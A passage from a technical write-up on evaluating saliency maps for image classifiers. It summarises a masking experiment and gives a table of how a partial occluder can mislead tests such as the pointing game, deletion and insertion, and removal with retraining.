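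The experiment also confirms that masks can leak information about the class. Schwenke and Atzmueller masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input, then trained new networks on the rest. Depending on the method, these networks were on average 22 to 54 percentage points more accurate than the remaining inputs logically allowed.

### How an occluder can mislead each test

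| Test | What it asks | How an occluder could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game or share of brightness, with a box | Is the map bright in the area around the object? | The box contains the occluder, so marks on it count as correct. |
| The same scores, with an outline of the visible part | Is the map bright on the visible object? | If the network really uses the occluder, a faithful mark on it counts as an error. |
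| Random weights or shuffled labels | Does the map depend on what the network learned? | The map can change completely and still have marked the occluder in the trained network. |
| DiFull | Does the map leave out images that cannot affect the score? | The occluder is in the same cell as the object, where any positive mark counts as correct. |
| Removable bird parts | Do the scores match the effect of removing each part? | Removing a part that is already fully hidden changes nothing, so the part seems unimportant even if uncovering it would raise the score. |
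| Logical data sets | Do needed inputs score higher than irrelevant ones? | No input hides another, so a good result may not carry over to partial occlusion. |
| Deletion and insertion | Do the top-ranked pixels support the prediction? | Removing the occluder may leave the score unchanged or raise it, so an accurate sensitivity map does badly. |
| Removal with retraining | Do the top-ranked pixels contain information about the class? | The occluder may be informative in the data set even if the original network ignores it, and the shape of the removed area may reveal the hidden part. |
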